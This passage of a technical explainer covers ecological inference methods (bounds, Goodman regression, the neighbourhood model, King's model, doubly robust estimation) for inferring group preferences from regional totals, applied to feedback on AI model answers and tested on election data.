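Another rule gives nearly the opposite answer. Cho and Judge, whose work Cho and Manski describe, prefer the split of votes that could arise in the most ways. In region 1, that split has three supporters among A's ten members and 32 among B's 90, so the groups barely differ. The two rules give different answers from the same totals because each adds its own principle for choosing among splits that fit those totals equally well.

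### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

A developer may be willing to make a mild assumption about how groups behave. Manski studies assumptions that limit a quantity to a range without determining its exact value. In one example, a standard prediction tool puts a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer at 9 percent, and about 3.4 percent of women are heavy drinkers. Among women who share her other characteristics, the risk for heavy drinkers could be anything from 0 to 100 percent without further assumptions, while the risk for the rest is between 5.8 and 9.3 percent. If a doctor assumes that heavy drinking does not lower the risk, and that the risk for women who are not heavy drinkers is at least 8 percent, the range for heavy drinkers narrows to between 9 and 37 percent.

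An assumption about a large group can therefore greatly narrow the possible range for a small one. In region 1, assuming that at least 33 percent of B prefers answer 1 implies that at most 53 percent of A does. A small error in the assumption also has a large effect, since raising B's minimum by one percentage point lowers A's maximum by nine.

Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, connect the regions by assuming that each group's expected support rate changes linearly with the region's composition. The regional totals then determine everything about these lines except the slope for one of the groups, and the Duncan-Davis bounds limit that slope. In the three-region example, if the support rates follow these lines exactly, A's overall support is between 32 and 92 percent.

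The researchers tested their method on 459 datasets in which the true group rates were known. Where the data fitted the method's rules, the new bounds were about 45 percent narrower on average than the Duncan-Davis bounds and contained the true rate more than 97 percent of the time. The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* extends the test to 8,430 datasets. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks, 88 percent of the real datasets fitted the rules, and the results were similar. For the other 12 percent, the method uses the Duncan-Davis bounds unchanged.

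### Monotone ecological inference

Elzayn and colleagues assume only the direction of certain differences, an approach they call monotone ecological inference. They consider two patterns that regional totals conceal:

- **The gap within regions** is positive if A's members support answer 1 more than B's members in the same region do. The average gives more weight to larger and more mixed regions.
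- **The context effect** is positive if people in the same group support answer 1 more in regions where A is more numerous.

Both are average covariances, and together they account for the whole difference between the groups. If G is the first and C the second, then

a − b = (G + C) / m,

where m is the average of x(1 − x) across regions, weighted by size. In the example, m is 0.18.

Two common ways of getting a single estimate each set one of these terms to zero. Regression assumes that C is zero, which gives 80 percent support in A and 30 percent in B. The neighbourhood model assumes that G is zero, which is true if everyone in a region has the same chance of preferring answer 1, regardless of group. It gives 53 percent in A and 43.5 percent in B. Elzayn and colleagues point out that G and C can't both be zero if the groups differ overall, because their sum is then not zero.

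Assuming the sign of a term is weaker than assuming that the term is exactly zero. A developer might believe that A's members like answer 1 at least as much as their neighbours in B do, without knowing the size of the difference. Or the developer might assume only that G and C do not have opposite signs, which the researchers call contextual reinforcement. This assumption would hold if local norms or policies amplified an existing difference between the groups. The table shows what each assumption implies for the example.

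| Assumption | Support in A | Support in B | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–100% | 20–60% | −40 to +80 |
| G is not negative | 53–100% | 20–43.5% | +9.5 to +80 |
| C is not negative | 20–80% | 30–60% | −40 to +50 |
| Contextual reinforcement | 53–80% | 30–43.5% | +9.5 to +50 |

Under contextual reinforcement, the range runs from the neighbourhood estimate to the regression estimate. Contextual reinforcement holds if either G or C is zero, so anyone who accepts either point estimate must accept it too. The direction of the gap then follows from the regional trend. Answer 1 does better where A is more numerous, so A must like it more.

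This rules out the earlier pattern in which only 40 percent of A prefers answer 1, because overall support in B would then be higher, at 50 percent. The pattern with 70 percent remains possible.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to the difference in Covid-19 vaccination rates between Republicans and other voters, using data from 3,115 US counties. With no assumption beyond the data, the Republican rate could have been from 77.4 percentage points lower to 52.8 points higher. If contextual reinforcement holds, it was between 5.5 and 47.9 points lower, a range 67 percent narrower. The vaccination rate was between 33 and 56 percent for Republicans and between 61 and 81 percent for Democrats, who here include third-party voters.

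To check the assumption, the researchers matched health records with voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and members of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. The matched people may not have been representative, so the researchers used these data only to support the signs of the two terms. One weakness is that the composition figures describe people who voted in 2020, whereas the vaccination rates cover all residents.

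Contextual reinforcement can also fail badly, as it does for the 1968 vote for the segregationist George Wallace. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. Contextual reinforcement would then imply that Black residents supported him more than white residents did. But white support was higher where more Black people lived, and a survey found that only 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for Wallace. The same could happen with feedback on AI models if a question is contentious enough for one group to react against the other's presence.

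### Whether the bounds are too wide to act on

The usual objection to Duncan-Davis bounds is that they rarely settle anything. Jiang and colleagues describe them as generally "relatively wide". In the example, both groups' ranges include 50 percent, so a developer can't tell which answer either group prefers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A's reward for answer 1 could be anything from 1.39 points below that of answer 2 to infinitely far above it. The extremes require unusual behaviour, such as complete agreement among A's members in all three regions. Even if excluding such cases seems sensible, it requires an assumption about how people behave.

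Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision being made. If a developer presents any answer that at least 10 percent of every group supports, answer 1 qualifies, because at least 20 percent of each group supports it. A model intended for B's members in region 1 should favour answer 2, because at most 39 percent of them prefer answer 1.

Cho and Manski describe an example in which Cross and Manski asked whether Bill Clinton would still have won the 1996 US presidential election if each state's mix of ages and ethnic groups had matched the forecast for 2004, and every group in every state had voted as it did in 1996. They could not tell how each group had voted, but the bounds showed that he would have received between 302 and 477 electoral votes, above the 270 he needed to win. With the mix forecast for 2020, which differed more from that of 1996, the range was 51 to 538, so he could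 have won or lost.

Bounds can also show that an assumption is false. Manski assumed that, among 50-year-old American men with the same blood-pressure status, Black and white men had equal life expectancy. Combined with published averages, this implied that men without high blood pressure would live another 41.0 years on average, and men with it another 7.3. Both figures fell outside the bounds, so the assumption was false. A developer can apply the same test to any estimate of group preferences, although passing it proves little when the bounds are wide.

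Cho and Manski recommend starting with the bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, beginning with the most plausible. In the three-region example, assuming contextual reinforcement is enough to show that most of A prefers answer 1 and most of B prefers answer 2, so anyone who disputes that conclusion knows which assumption to challenge.

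## Point estimates by regression and the assumption behind them

To train a model for group A, a developer may need a single support rate instead of a range. To get one from regional feedback, the developer has to make an assumption about how support within each group varies between regions. The most common assumption is that this variation is unrelated to each group's share of the region's population. Linear regression can then estimate the support rate for both groups.

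### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman proposed the method in 1953. The developer plots each region as a point, with group A's share of the feedback-givers on the horizontal axis and the choice share of answer 1 on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line by least squares. If a region contained only members of A, its choice share would equal A's support rate, so the line's height at 100 percent is the estimate for A. Its height at zero is the estimate for B.

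In the three-region example, A's shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent and the choice shares are 35, 45 and 60 percent. The choice share rises by half a point for each point of A's share, and the line is

choice share = 0.30 + 0.50 × A's share.

The estimates are therefore 30 percent for B and 80 percent for A. The estimate for A is also a weighted sum of the three choice shares:

1.74 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.45 − 0.89 × 0.35 ≈ 0.80.

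The weights add up to 1, but one is negative and another is greater than 1, because the line has to extend well past the last region to reach 100 percent. A one-point error in region 3's choice share moves A's estimate by 1.74 points.

To see when the line gives the right answer, let x be A's share of a region, n the number of people who gave feedback there, and a and b the two groups' support rates in that region. The constancy assumption is that a group's expected support rate does not depend on a region's composition or size:

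E(a | x, n) = α and E(b | x, n) = β, for every x and n.

Support may still differ between regions, as long as the differences are unrelated to composition and size. Write a = α + u and b = β + v, where u and v are a region's departures from the averages. The accounting identity becomes

choice share = β + (α − β)x + [xu + (1 − x)v].

Under the constancy assumption, the term in square brackets averages zero at every composition. With unlimited regions of varying composition, the fitted line would therefore equal β at zero percent and α at 100 percent, so both rates are identified.

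Zax (2018) points out in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* that regression would be unnecessary under a stricter version of the assumption, in which the rates are exactly the same everywhere. Two regions would determine both rates, and every other region would lie on the same line. A weaker version averages over people instead of regions and lets support vary with region size in some ways. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* shows that the regression must then weight each region by its number of people.

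The error can be large when constancy fails. Two patterns described earlier both fit the three choice shares, with B's support rising with A's share. In the first, A's support is 70 percent everywhere and B's is 35 percent overall. In the second, A's support is 40 percent everywhere and B's is 50 percent overall. Regression uses only the choice shares and the compositions, so it gives 80 percent for A and 30 percent for B in both cases. For the second pattern, these estimates wrongly show most of A preferring answer 1 and A's support exceeding B's.

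### The neighbourhood model

The neighbourhood model, a rival to Goodman's regression, came out of a dispute over Los Angeles County's electoral districts that went to trial in 1989. The plaintiffs had to show that Hispanic voters supported different candidates from other voters, and they used Goodman's regression to do so. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) proposed the neighbourhood model in response, in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*. They had consulted for the county's lawyers, so they had a stake in the result, but their argument can be checked with arithmetic.

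Under this model, people in the same region behave alike on average, whatever their group. In the three-region example, support for answer 1 in both groups is 35 percent in region 1, 45 percent in region 2 and 60 percent in region 3. This gives the earlier estimates of 53 percent for A (3.5 + 13.5 + 36 = 53 of its 100 members) and 43.5 percent for B (31.5 + 31.5 + 24 = 87 of its 200). The estimates differ because a larger share of A's members live in region 3, where answer 1 is most popular.

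In Los Angeles the two methods supported opposite conclusions. For one candidate in a 1982 congressional primary, regression estimated support at 88 percent among Hispanic voters and 27 percent among others, while the neighbourhood model estimated 57 and 47 percent. The difference comes from how the methods divide each precinct's votes between the groups. In one precinct in that year's primary for sheriff, with 50 Hispanic registered voters and 450 others, the line fitted to all precincts predicted 42.5 votes for the main Hispanic candidate. Regression attributes 9.2 of those votes to Hispanic voters, while a version of the neighbourhood model that uses the same line attributes 4.25 to them.

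The regional figures can't settle which division is right. In the three-region example, the following support rates reproduce every choice share exactly:

a = 0.80 − s(1 − x) and b = 0.30 + sx.

The number s measures how fast support in both groups rises with A's share of the region. Setting s to 0 gives the constancy model, and 0.5 gives the neighbourhood model. Any value from −0.22 to 0.89 keeps all the rates between 0 and 100 percent. Adding regions on the same line could narrow that range, but s = 0 and s = 0.5 would fit equally well no matter how many were added. Freedman and colleagues concluded that neither model "can be tested at all seriously" with aggregate data alone.

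Zax disputes this. If each group's support can change in a straight line with the group's own share of the region, the formula for the choice share includes an x² term. The straight-line version of the neighbourhood model has no such term, so a clear curve in the data would refute it. But a curve would also refute constancy, and data that lie on a straight line, as in the example, are consistent with both. The more general neighbourhood model, in which each region has its own rate, fits any choice shares.

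Zax also shows that with three or more groups, regression can recover how each group's support depends on its own share, provided the other groups' shares have no effect on that support. The result fails if members of one group react to the presence of another.

Other data can make one assumption less credible. Freedman and colleagues found that 54 percent of Hispanic registered voters were Democrats in precincts with few Hispanic residents, compared with about 90 percent in heavily Hispanic ones. As the Hispanic share of residents rose, the proportion of Hispanic citizens of voting age who had finished high school fell from 70 to 24 percent. Party and education both predict votes, so these differences are strong evidence against constancy in Los Angeles. They are weaker evidence for the neighbourhood model, because people may differ both from members of their own group elsewhere and from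 their neighbours.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* describes another weakness of the neighbourhood model, which is that it can generally hold at only one level of geography. Suppose it holds in regions 2 and 3 of the example, and a data provider merges them. In the merged region, 55 percent of A's members and about 50 percent of B's prefer answer 1, so the groups now differ within a region. If the developer still applies the model to the merged figures, the estimated overall share of A's members who prefer answer 1 falls from 53 to 51 percent.

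### The ecological fallacy

The 1968 vote for George Wallace is a clear case of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern across areas also holds across individuals. Wallace won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* plots his vote in each county against the Black share of its voting-age population.

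In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents. Extending the regression line to an entirely Black county correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him. In North Carolina, he did better in counties with more Black residents, so the same method suggests that Black voters preferred him, although the survey mentioned earlier put his support among Black voters in the former Confederacy at only 0.3 percent.

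Observers at the time attributed North Carolina's pattern to white voters, many of whom had turned against the Democratic administration after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Constancy would have required white voters in lowland counties with many Black residents to support Wallace at the same expected rate as white voters in mountain counties with few. A developer with only county totals could not tell whether those totals resembled South Carolina's or North Carolina's.

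A correlation across areas can have the opposite sign from the same correlation across people. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed this with data from the 1930 US census. Among residents aged ten or over, about 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.12. Across the nine census divisions it was −0.62, because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate.

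Robinson explained that this can happen because the correlation across individuals depends on how many people in each area have both traits, while the correlation across areas depends only on each area's totals. He concluded that one correlation cannot substitute for the other. With the regression he published three years later, Goodman tried to specify when data on areas do reveal something about people. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, he also warned against simply assuming constancy.

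### Constancy among similar regions

The assumption that a group's average preference is the same in every region is rarely plausible across a whole country. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* notes that it would require white voters in Seattle to have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican part of rural Georgia. For feedback on a model's answers, it would require older people in a capital city to like an answer as much, on average, as older people in farming districts.

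A developer can weaken the assumption by comparing only similar regions. Let z stand for traits measured in each region, such as income or population density. Conditional constancy is the assumption that

E(a | z, x, n) = E(a | z) and E(b | z, x, n) = E(b | z).

Support in each group may now vary with income or density. But among regions with the same values of z, knowing a region's composition and size must not change the support the developer expects in either group.

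Suppose there are four equally large regions, two rural and two urban. In the rural regions, 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B support answer 1. In the urban regions, 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B do.

| Region | Type | Group A's share | Choice share of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rural | 10% | 24% |
| 2 | Rural | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | Urban | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | Urban | 70% | 71% |

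One line fitted to all four points gives estimates of 100 percent for A and 13 percent for B, but the true overall rates are 75 and 30 percent. The line is too steep because A's members are concentrated in urban regions, where both groups like answer 1 more.

Fitting separate lines for rural and urban regions recovers all four rates exactly. The developer then averages each group's rural and urban rates, weighted by how many of its members are in each type of region. With 100 people per region, A has 40 members in rural regions and 120 in urban ones, so its overall rate is (40 × 60 + 120 × 80) / 160 = 75 percent.

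When z is a number such as average income, a single regression can do the same work. If each group's support changes in a straight line with z, the accounting identity gives

expected choice share = (c₀ + c₁z)x + (d₀ + d₁z)(1 − x).

The regression must therefore include each trait multiplied by each group's share. Adding income only as a separate term forces the estimated gap between A and B to be the same in rich and poor regions. Zax observes that most published regressions omit these products. After fitting the formula, the developer sets x to 1 and keeps each region's actual z to predict what the choice share would be if everyone there belonged to A. A's estimate is the average of these predictions, weighted by the number of A's members in each region. The developer calculates B's estimate the same way, but sets x to 0 and weights by the number of B's members.

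Some researchers have resisted this kind of adjustment, arguing that removing the effect of income removes part of the answer to whether groups differ. The final averaging meets that objection because it averages each group's estimates over the places where its members live. In the four-region example, A's concentration in cities still counts towards its 75 percent.

Choosing the traits is harder, because they must account for every systematic link between a region's composition and support within a group, and the regional figures can't be used to check that they do. Conditional constancy holds if, among regions with the same z, the expected choice of a person from a given group does not depend on which region they live in. This condition is stronger than necessary, but it can be judged by considering why people live where they do. For example, if people who distrust technology tend to leave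 cities, the traits should include population density.

Adding traits can also make the estimate less stable, because it relies on the variation in composition that remains among regions with the same traits. In the Wallace example, a natural trait to include is the proportion of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties where this proportion was similar, white attitudes might well be unrelated to the present Black share. But the 1860 proportion predicts the present Black share so closely that little variation is left, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* warns that the resulting regression would be highly unstable.

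### What King's model adds

Goodman's regression does not restrict estimated support rates to between 0 and 100 percent. For one candidate in Los Angeles, Freedman and colleagues estimated Hispanic support at 231 percent. For another candidate, they estimated support among other voters at −5 percent.

In 1997, the political scientist Gary King published a model that uses those limits. It treats each region's pair of support rates as a random draw from a two-dimensional bell curve, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 100 percent. The accounting identity also restricts each region's pair to a line. In region 3 of the running example, one end of the line is 33 percent support in A and 100 percent in B, and the other end is 100 percent in A and 0 percent in B. The model estimates the shape of the bell curve from all regions together, then finds the most plausible part of each region's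 line.

This gives the developer estimates for every region and for the whole population, and it often makes the overall estimates more precise. The regional estimates depend partly on the assumed bell curve, especially on its correlation between A's support and B's. Even with unlimited regions, the developer would not learn the exact rates in any particular mixed region.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* concludes that King's basic model needs the same constancy assumption as Goodman's regression, because it draws every region's rates from the same distribution, whatever the region's composition. In the running example, the lines for all three regions cross at 80 percent for A and 30 percent for B, so King's model would point to the same estimates as the regression. The lines would cross there even if the neighbourhood model were true.

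An extended version of the model lets the centre of the curve vary with regional traits. In *If the Assumption Fits*, Cho thinks the basic model's assumptions often do not suit aggregate data. Cho agrees that the extension can correct some of the basic model's faults, but finds it difficult to apply properly in most cases.

King's calculations also become difficult with more than two groups or answers, so researchers have turned to models of the number of people who choose each answer. One widely used version treats everyone in a region as choosing with the same probabilities, even though it estimates a separate rate for each group. This can overstate how much the totals vary. Suppose that 50 people are certain to choose answer 1 and another 50 are certain to choose answer 2. The total for answer 1 is always 50, but the model treats it as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, which would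 typically vary by about five. A later version avoids this problem by modeling each group's choices separately. In both versions, the expected share of people choosing each answer is still a straight-line function of the region's group composition.

### The doubly robust estimator

Conditional constancy does not specify how support changes with income or density. The relation may be curved, or income may matter only in cities. If the developer picks the wrong formula, the estimates can be wrong even though the assumption holds. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, Cory McCartan and Shiro Kuriwaki introduce an estimator that reduces this risk.

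The first step is a regression on many versions of the traits, such as powers, curves and combinations, each multiplied by the groups' shares. With so many terms, an ordinary regression could fit chance variation, so the estimator penalises large coefficients, using the penalty strength that best predicts regions left out of the fit.

The penalty pulls the estimates away from their true values. To correct this, the second step calculates a weight for each region. Averaging the choice shares with these weights would itself give an estimate of the group's support. The third step instead applies the weights to the regression's errors and adds the result to the first estimate.

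The running example shows the correction at work. Suppose a penalised regression gives 70 percent for A and 35 percent for B, instead of 80 and 30. It then predicts choice shares of 38.5, 45.5 and 56 percent, which miss the actual shares by −3.5, −0.5 and +4 points. Applying the earlier weights for A to these errors gives

1.74 × 4 + 0.16 × (−0.5) − 0.89 × (−3.5) ≈ 10 points,

which restores A's estimate to 80 percent.

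Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the regression or the weights have the correct form. The calculation gives each region a score, and the standard error comes from the spread of these scores. McCartan and Kuriwaki have released software for it called seine. The estimate can still fall outside 0 to 100 percent.

Double robustness protects only against mistakes in the formula. It does not help if regions differ in some unmeasured way that affects both composition and support, because then the regression and the weights are both wrong. The same paper provides a sensitivity analysis for that case and a test, with limited power, for curves that conditional constancy rules out.

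### Enough regions and enough variation

Regression needs at least as many regions with linearly independent compositions as there are groups. Compositions are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of one region, 30, 50 and 20 percent of another, and 40, 40 and 20 percent of a third. The third region's composition is the average of the other two, so it adds no independent equation and the three support rates remain undetermined.

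Combining traits quickly produces more groups than there are regions. Two sexes, five age bands and four levels of education make 40 groups. In GlobalOpinionQA, the average question has figures from about 14 countries, so the developer would have about 14 equations for 40 unknown rates. Adding the product of each group's share and a regional trait such as income raises the number of unknowns to 80.

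A developer could reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that sex, age and education each add a fixed amount to support. This leaves nine: a starting level, one difference for sex, four for age and three for education. It also removes the need for joint counts, since the choice share depends only on the separate totals for each trait. But the assumption implies that the gap between men and women is the same at every age and level of education. If young women hold a view that neither young men nor older women share, this regression cannot detect it.

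Having enough regions is not sufficient if their compositions barely differ. Women make up about half of the people almost everywhere, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* gives the gender gap in elections as a typical unstable estimate. With two groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

scatter around the line / (√number of regions × standard deviation of composition).

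Suppose there are 14 regions whose choice shares typically lie 5 points from the regression line. If the share of women has a standard deviation of 1 point across regions, the standard error of the estimated gap between women and men is about 134 points, which makes the estimate useless. For a group whose share has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 7 points. Reducing it to 13 points for women would take 1,400 regions. More feedback from the same regions would reduce only the scatter that comes from small samples, not the scatter that comes from real differences between regions.

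Small groups present a related difficulty. If a group never exceeds 5 percent of any region, the regression has to extrapolate from 5 percent to 100, and small errors in the slope become large errors in the estimate. With forty groups, the average share is 2.5 percent, so even a dataset with thousands of regions may require this extrapolation. Chance alone can then produce impossible estimates, even when constancy holds.

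A single unusual region can also distort the estimate. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* simulates 20 precincts in which 50.8 percent of a group supports a candidate. Most of the precincts contain few members of the group. Regression estimates the group's support at 50.9 percent, and King's model estimates it at 51.1 percent. Adding one precinct where the group makes up 90 percent of the people and all its members support the candidate raises the group's true support only to 53 percent, but the regression estimate becomes more than 40 points too high. King's model is also far off, though somewhat less so. Including a trait that distinguishes the added precinct brings the regression estimate back to 51 percent.

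### How redrawing regions changes the estimates

Regional boundaries are often drawn for administrative convenience, but they can affect the estimates. Suppose four districts of equal size give feedback. Group A makes up 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the districts, and the shares choosing answer 1 are 30, 50, 40 and 60 percent, in the same order. The data provider may release the data for each district separately or combine the districts into two larger regions.

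| Regions in the released data | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate districts | 69% | 29% |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 60% | 35% |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 105% | 5% |
| 1 with 4, and 2 with 3 | None | None |

The people and their choices are the same in every row. In the last row, both regions are 40 percent A and have a choice share of 45 percent, so the regression has no variation between regions to estimate from.

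Robinson found a similar dependence in the census data. The correlation between the Black share of the population and the illiteracy rate was 0.95 across the nine divisions and 0.77 across the 48 states, but the correlation across individuals was 0.20. Merging areas averages out some of the scatter, so the correlation can rise without the line getting steeper. This can make a regression on a few large regions look more trustworthy than one on many small regions, even though the large regions contain less information.

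If each person's expected choice depended only on their group, different ways of combining districts would give the same estimates apart from chance. A developer with data for small districts can therefore combine them in several ways and compare the results. Differences too large to be due to chance count against constancy. Agreement is weaker evidence for constancy, because estimates can also agree when it is false. In the three-region example, merging any two regions leaves the regression estimates at 80 and 30 percent even if the neighbourhood model is true, because every merged region lies on the original line.

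## How far the estimates miss where the true answers are known

A developer who has only regional feedback can't find out how wrong an estimate is. But a few election datasets include the true group rates, so researchers can estimate those rates from area totals and check the results. Shiro Kuriwaki and Cory McCartan did this twice in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. Both times, the estimates tended to make groups look more different than they were.

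### Party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina publishes its list of registered voters, which gives each person's race, party and precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan reduced the records of about 5.1 million people to totals for 2,465 precincts, then tried to recover the percentage of each racial group registered as Democrats. Goodman's regression, King's model and the widely used count model used no other information about the precincts. The fourth method, their own doubly robust estimator, adjusted for education, income, age, population density and distance to a large city or university.

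| | True figure | Regression | King's model | Count model | Doubly robust, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White voters | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Black voters | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic voters | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 12.3% | 28.7% |
| Gap between Black and White voters, in points | 54.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 66.6 |

Every method overstated Democratic registration among Black voters and understated it among White voters. King's model did worst, estimating a 72-point gap between the two groups when the true gap was 54 points. According to the paper's text, the overstatement for Black voters was about 10 to 20 points, but the estimates in its table are 9.5 to 12 points too high.

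For these two groups, adjusting for traits cut the error in the gap by less than one point compared with plain regression. The 6-point reduction that the researchers credit to the adjustment is relative to King's model. They suggest that racial composition may vary too little among places equally far from a city for the adjustment to do much. Republicans make up 2.8 percent of Black voters, but the adjusted estimate was −4.1 percent, further from the truth than regression's −1.6 percent.

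Adjusting for traits mattered a great deal for Hispanic voters. They make up only 5 percent of the state's registered voters and no more than 27 percent of any precinct, so a regression has to extrapolate far beyond the data. Estimates from regression and the count model both showed Hispanic voters as less Democratic than White voters, when they were actually 14 points more Democratic. King's model got the order right but put the difference at 72 points. With traits included, the estimated difference was 11 points, but the estimated share of Hispanic voters with no party was still 15 points too high.

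The reported standard errors did not reflect the size of these errors. Regression missed the Hispanic figure by 25 points with a standard error of 0.3, and King's model missed it by 53 points with a standard error of 1.1. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary with a different draw of precincts and doesn't include the error that arises when the constancy assumption is false. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* reports the same problem in simulations. Over 1,000 simulated datasets in which constancy held only after adjustment, 95 percent confidence intervals from unadjusted regression contained the truth 31 percent of the time, and those from King's model 22 percent.

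The count model's estimates also depended on how the researchers grouped a small party. They had merged Libertarians, who are 0.6 percent of North Carolina's voters, with voters who had no party. When they listed Libertarians separately, the estimate for Black Democrats fell from 83.3 to 42.4 percent, going from 10 points too high to 31 points too low. A developer whose feedback form has a rarely used option, such as "both answers are equally bad", should therefore check whether merging it with another option changes the results.

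### A case where adjustment worked

Traits helped more in Miami, where *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* used 1,759 precincts to estimate the share of each racial group registered as Republicans. Plain regression overestimated the share by 9 points for both White and Hispanic voters and gave negative shares for Black and Asian voters. Adding 16 numerical traits and indicators for the county and its subdivisions reduced the error to 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters improved by more than ten points but remained very uncertain, because few Asian voters live in the area.

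In Miami, the researchers knew to adjust for Cuban origin, because Cuban Americans lean more Republican than other Hispanic groups and the Census Bureau reports where they live. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters are of Cuban origin, 40 percent of Hispanic voters are Republicans, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. The researchers also adjusted for past election results, which are closely related to party registration. A developer might use each region's choices on earlier, similar questions in the same way, but neither study tested whether these would work as well.

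Estimates for a single region can be poor even when the overall estimates are good. With all traits included, the typical error for a single Miami precinct was 7 points for White voters, 10 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters. A developer who needs group A's preference in one region should expect larger errors than for group A as a whole.

### Ticket splitting in 2020

The second test in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* concerns ticket splitting, which is voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's U.S. House candidate. The groups are Biden voters and Trump voters, and the choice is between two House candidates. Officials publish separate totals for each contest, so researchers usually have to infer how many people split their tickets. For this test, Kuriwaki and McCartan had anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020,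 which show every choice a voter made. They used 63 congressional districts, with a median of 177 precincts each.

In these records, 5.2 percent of people who voted for Biden or Trump chose the other party's House candidate. Most methods gave lower figures. More than half of the count model's estimates were 2 to 3 points too low, an error of about half the true figure. Regression missed by 3.4 points on average, even after the researchers limited its estimates to between 0 and 100 percent. Adjusting for traits helped only modestly, perhaps because most traits were available only for whole counties. The most accurate method was an older one by the political scientist Søren Thomsen, which assumes that voters' leanings in the two contests follow a joint bell curve. It also tended to underestimate, and it can't handle more than two groups or include traits.

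In Wisconsin's 8th district, for example, 16 percent of Biden voters in the available records voted for the Republican incumbent, Michael Gallagher. The regression line gives an estimate of 9 percent and implies that 102 percent of Trump voters chose him. The estimated difference between the two groups is therefore 93 points, when the true difference can't be more than 84.

According to the paper, the estimates overstate racial polarization in one test and understate ticket splitting in the other. These are the same error, because both make the groups' choices appear further apart than they are.

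### Why the errors exaggerate group differences

The estimates miss because a group's preferences vary with where its members live. Black voters in North Carolina are more Democratic in places with many Black residents than in mixed places. Biden and Trump voters rarely split their tickets in precincts that voted almost unanimously for their own candidate. Regression extends its line to a place containing only one group, so the places closest to that extreme have the most influence, even though the group's members are least typical there. Such places are also rare in North Carolina, where only 17 precincts are more than 90 percent Black.

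The same thing can happen in the three-region example. Suppose support for answer 1 rises with A's share of the region in both groups:

| Region | Group A's share | Choice share of answer 1 | Support in A | Support in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 62% | 32% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 66% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 72% | 42% |

Overall, 69 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B prefer answer 1, a gap of 34 points. Regression still gives 80 and 30 percent, a gap of 50 points. The 80 percent is the support A would have in a region where everyone belonged to A, if the trend across regions continued. No such region exists, and A's actual support is 11 points lower.

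Elzayn and colleagues give an exact formula for this error when there are many regions:

estimated gap − true gap = C / V.

C is the context effect defined earlier, which is positive if people in the same group support answer 1 more in regions where A's share is larger. V is the variance of A's share across regions. In the example, C is 0.0068 and V is 0.042, so the error is 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

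The formula also shows when regression would err in the other direction. If A likes answer 1 more than B does, a positive C exaggerates the gap, while a negative C shrinks or reverses it. Regression should therefore exaggerate the gap under contextual reinforcement, the assumption that local conditions amplify differences between groups. In the 1968 Wallace vote in North Carolina, the context effect instead reversed the apparent gap. Errors are even less predictable for small groups, as the Hispanic estimates show.

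Neither test involved feedback on AI models, so applying the results to alignment is an inference. If preferences about model answers follow the same pattern, a developer who trains on regression estimates will build models that exaggerate how much groups disagree. The Bradley-Terry formula would carry the error into the rewards. If the North Carolina figures were support rates for two answers, the reward gaps for Black and White voters would be 2.45 points apart using the true rates and 3.63 points apart using the estimates from King's model. A model steered towards one group would then give that group's majority answer too often, and members who live in mixed areas would be represented worst.

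### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A confounder is a trait linked both to a region's composition and to support within a group. A developer can adjust for the ones that someone has measured. For the rest, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The method comes from work on cause and effect by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, who compared a "long" regression that includes a hidden variable with the "short" one that omits it in *Long Story Short* (2021). McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted it to data on areas:

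|bias| ≤ ρ × S × K₁ × K₂.

- **K₁** describes the link with choices. Its square is the fraction of the remaining variation in choice shares that the hidden trait would explain, after composition and the known traits have explained what they can.
- **K₂** describes the link with composition. Including the hidden trait would change the doubly robust estimator's weights for the regions. If q is the fraction of variation in the new weights that the old ones miss, K₂² = q / (1 − q). Very roughly, q is high if the hidden trait predicts composition well among regions that are otherwise alike.
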